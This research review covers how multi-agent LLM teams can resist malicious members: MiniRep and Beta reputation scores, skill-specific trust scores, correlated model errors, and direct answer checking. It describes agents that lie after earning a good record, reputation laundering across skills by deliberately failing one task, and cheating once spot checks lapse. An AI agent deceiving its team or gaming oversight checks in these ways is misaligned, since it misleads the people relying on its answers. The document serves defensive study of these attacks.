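Each team had ten agents, three of them malicious. The agents came from seven models: Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Flash, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax. The teams worked through 100 competition maths problems, 100 Python programming tasks and 100 short texts whose emotions they had to label. Four team line-ups, four choices of malicious agents and seven attacks gave 112 attack conditions for each set of tasks.

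| Average score (%) | Plain majority | Beta score | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no attack | 59.25 | 55.25 | 66.75 |
| Maths, attacked | 43.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming, no attack | 79.50 | 76.75 | 77.75 |
| Programming, attacked | 51.75 | 73.87 | 78.15 |
| Emotions (all labels correct), no attack | 18.50 | 21.50 | 21.75 |
| Emotions (all labels correct), attacked | 10.71 | 19.59 | 21.16 |

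Under attack, MiniRep beat the plain majority vote by 18 points in maths and 26 in programming. The much simpler Beta score beat it by 11 and 22 points. Without an attack, the plain majority vote was slightly better than MiniRep in programming, and also in emotion labelling when partly correct answers earned partial credit. In maths teams of weaker models, MiniRep did no better than the Beta score under attack (35.7 against 36.0 per cent).

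The Beta score worked well even against agents that built up a good record before lying. In one programming test of the on-off attack, in which agents running highly ranked models were compromised, the majority vote scored 45 per cent, the Beta score 75 and MiniRep 81. Agents that lie on every task probably soon drop out of the seven whose votes count. A single lie on an important question, as in the contract example, is harder to stop and would barely change an average over 100 equally important tasks.

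It is unclear how much of MiniRep's advantage comes from reputation. MiniRep uses the small model's rating before the vote, while the Beta version gets the same rating only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without its records or without its check. In maths, the small model gave low ratings to about 98 per cent of the malicious answers, so the check may well explain most of the gain there. In programming, it gave low ratings to only about 30 per cent of them, and a version of EigenTrust that relied on past ratings scored 77.9 per cent under attack, almost the same as MiniRep.

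The tests also favoured the defence in some ways. MiniRep flags at most three in ten agents as suspicious, which was the share of attackers in the tests. It also needs to know which agents share a model. The researchers suggest that a registry such as ERC-8004 could supply this information, but owners there write their own registration files, so an attacker could name a different model for each copy. The agents only proposed answers and voted, so the results do not show whether malicious agents could have persuaded honest ones in a debate.

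### A separate score for each skill

Kimi and MiniMax ranked first and second of the seven models in maths, but sixth and seventh in programming and emotion labelling. Weighting votes on a maths problem by past accuracy in programming would therefore give the wrong agents the most influence.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied scores that depend on the skill a task requires. They used them to choose one agent for each task, but a team could use the same scores to weight votes. An agent's score for skill *k* is

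Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ*n*ⱼ*o*ⱼ / Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ*n*ⱼ,

where *n*ⱼ is its number of attempts at skill *j*, *o*ⱼ is its average result, and *W*ₖⱼ is how much skill *j* counts as evidence about skill *k*. If every *W* is 1, the agent has a single score for everything. If *W* is 1 for the skill itself and 0 for the others, each skill has a separate score.

Splitting an agent's record by task type leaves less evidence for each score. Suppose an agent has succeeded at one of two phone tasks and 22 of 24 note-taking tasks. Its phone score is 0.5, but two attempts are little evidence. Its combined score is 0.88, which mostly reflects note-taking. A compromise is to count each note-taking task as a tenth of a phone task, which makes the phone score (1 + 2.2)/(2 + 2.4), or 0.73.

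Borrowing information across skills helps when agents differ a lot, each has few attempts per skill, and success at one skill predicts success at another. In a simulation with 12 agents and one attempt per skill, the chosen agent's true success rate fell short of the best agent's by 0.176 with separate scores and by 0.107 with borrowing. If the agents are much alike, a single score does as well and is simpler. If each agent has many attempts, separate scores work well on their own, and if the skills are unrelated, borrowing only adds errors.

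To see whether real agents differ enough, Xia and Wang analysed public results from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated phone, payment, music and other apps. Fourteen agents had each attempted 168 tasks across seven apps. The best single agent completed 48.8 per cent of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2 per cent and raised the average score, which gives partial credit, by 0.041.

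Some of that gain is probably luck. The researchers picked the best agent for each app and measured its advantage on the same tasks. With about 24 attempts per app, an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so picking the highest of 14 results favours agents that happened to do well. The gain also shrank as the number of attempts per app grew, from between 0.059 and 0.089 in subsets with 9 to 12 attempts, to 0.041 with 24, and 0.010 in a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to differences in how closely the skills are correlated, but luck would produce it too. A fair test would choose the agents on one half of the tasks and score them on the other.

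A less rigid method does without fixed skills. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent looks up past debates that resemble the current one and checks how often a peer was right when it gave similar answers. The agent then marks the peer's answer as high or low confidence, or leaves it unmarked if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Laundering a reputation from one skill to another

Borrowing makes an attack possible. Suppose an agent has done one note-taking task perfectly and has never tried a phone task. With a borrowing strength of 0.1, its phone score is (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1), which is 1. Both the borrowing strength and the number of note-taking tasks cancel out, so one success gives the same phone score as a thousand.

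Xia and Wang added such an agent, one that could not do phone tasks, to the AppWorld data. The agent was assigned all of them, and the shortfall from the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimating the borrowing strength from the data did not help, because honest agents' results on the two skills were closely correlated (0.86).

Their solution is to let agents borrow only if they have attempted the skill at least once. This reduced the damage to zero, but an attacker can get around it by deliberately failing one phone task. It then needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to take over again. With two or more failures, it did not succeed within the 64 tasks the researchers allowed, although by their formula 128 would be enough after two failures. An attacker that can complete a single phone task passes the test immediately, with a perfect score.

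The attack takes so little effort partly because the formula has no starting assumption. If it included the Beta formula's two imaginary reports, one perfect note-taking task would give a phone score of only 0.52, and 24 would give 0.77. Limits on how quickly an agent can build up evidence would then be useful, although Xia and Wang found them ineffective with the original formula.

### When the members make the same mistakes

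Voting works best when members make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same developer made the same mistakes more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

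A standard formula converts *N* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two members. As the team grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among the errors of nine models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes and sets a ceiling of about 2.6 for any number of similar judges.

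The problem is worse when the agents are copies of one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers from the same model. In the contract example, six members that are right 60 per cent of the time could outvote an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the six were copies with a correlation of 0.53, they would be worth only about 1.6 independent votes and should not outvote the more accurate agent.

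Some of these estimates overstate how dependent the models are, because models also agree when they are right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models classifying software were equivalent to 1.6 independent models. But the calculation treats all agreement as dependence, so five models that were always right would count as only one.

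MiniRep's limit on copies addresses only the simplest case, because it treats Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash as separate models even though one developer makes all three. Declared names can also hide a close relationship. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong, and they knew of no public link between the two. It would be better to base the limit on how often agents share mistakes than on which model they say they run on, but measuring shared mistakes requires questions with known answers.

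Good records of past accuracy can help when most agents share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A team that knew which model had done best on similar questions could have followed it instead of the majority.

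### A new model under an old name

That advantage disappears if the best agent's owner replaces its model. Neither MiniRep nor the AppWorld study tested such a change, but MiniRep's update rule suggests that a switch to a much worse model would soon reduce the agent's influence. In the earlier example, the agent's short-term quality fell from 0.85 to 0.49 after three poor answers. An improvement would take longer to show, because the short-term quality rises more slowly than it falls.

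The separate skill scores in the AppWorld study have no such short-term measure, so they would fall only slowly after a switch to a worse model, like the plain Beta score. The team would also have to detect the change separately for each skill, unless a drop in one score lowers the others.

### Checking the answer instead of its author

The strongest argument against all these scores is that a team needs to determine whether a particular answer is right, and the past accuracy of the agent that gave it is only indirect evidence. A reliable check of the answer itself works equally well on a newcomer, a copy, an agent with a new model, and an agent that turns malicious after building a perfect record. Agents can't game such a check by building up, laundering or stealing a reputation. When agents share a misconception, counting their votes repeats the mistake, so *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning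 Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind the answers.

Identifying the right answer or agent for each task could improve results much more than relying on the agents with the best records. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions on Colombian law, so a perfect check would have added 14 points to the majority's score, compared with six from following the best model. In AppWorld, choosing agents by skill raised the success rate by at most 5.4 points, while picking a successful agent for every task would have raised it by 31.

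Real checks are less reliable. A program that should look for numbers *less than* 0.5 apart may pass every example in the task even if it also accepts numbers exactly 0.5 apart, which is how the boundary attack works. If a language model does the checking, it may share the author's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. MiniRep's checker is a small Qwen model, as are three of the seven models it checked, so it may have accepted too many of their wrong answers.

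Checking is also of limited use when the team must choose an agent before any work exists. A team can have fourteen agents solve the same maths problem and then check their answers, but it should have only one agent send a payment. For some work, checking takes almost as much work as the job itself. Someone who checks a 60-page translation properly has to read both versions. Xia and Wang exclude translation, writing and summarising from their study because no program can judge them.

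A team can use an agent's record of accuracy to help decide which of its answers to check. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to check a translated clause and finds every error, and an undetected error would cost the publisher $1,500. If the translator is right 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss without a check is $75, which is less than the lawyer's fee. At 80 per cent, the expected loss rises to $300, so the check is worth paying for.

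But an agent that knows this rule can answer accurately until the publisher stops checking it, and then cheat. Random checks on trusted agents catch those that cheat repeatedly, but if the publisher checks one answer in ten, an agent that cheats only once has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with it. The publisher should therefore check the most important clauses regardless of which agent translated them. If an error would cost $100,000, a $200 check is worth the money even when the translator is right 99 per cent of the time.
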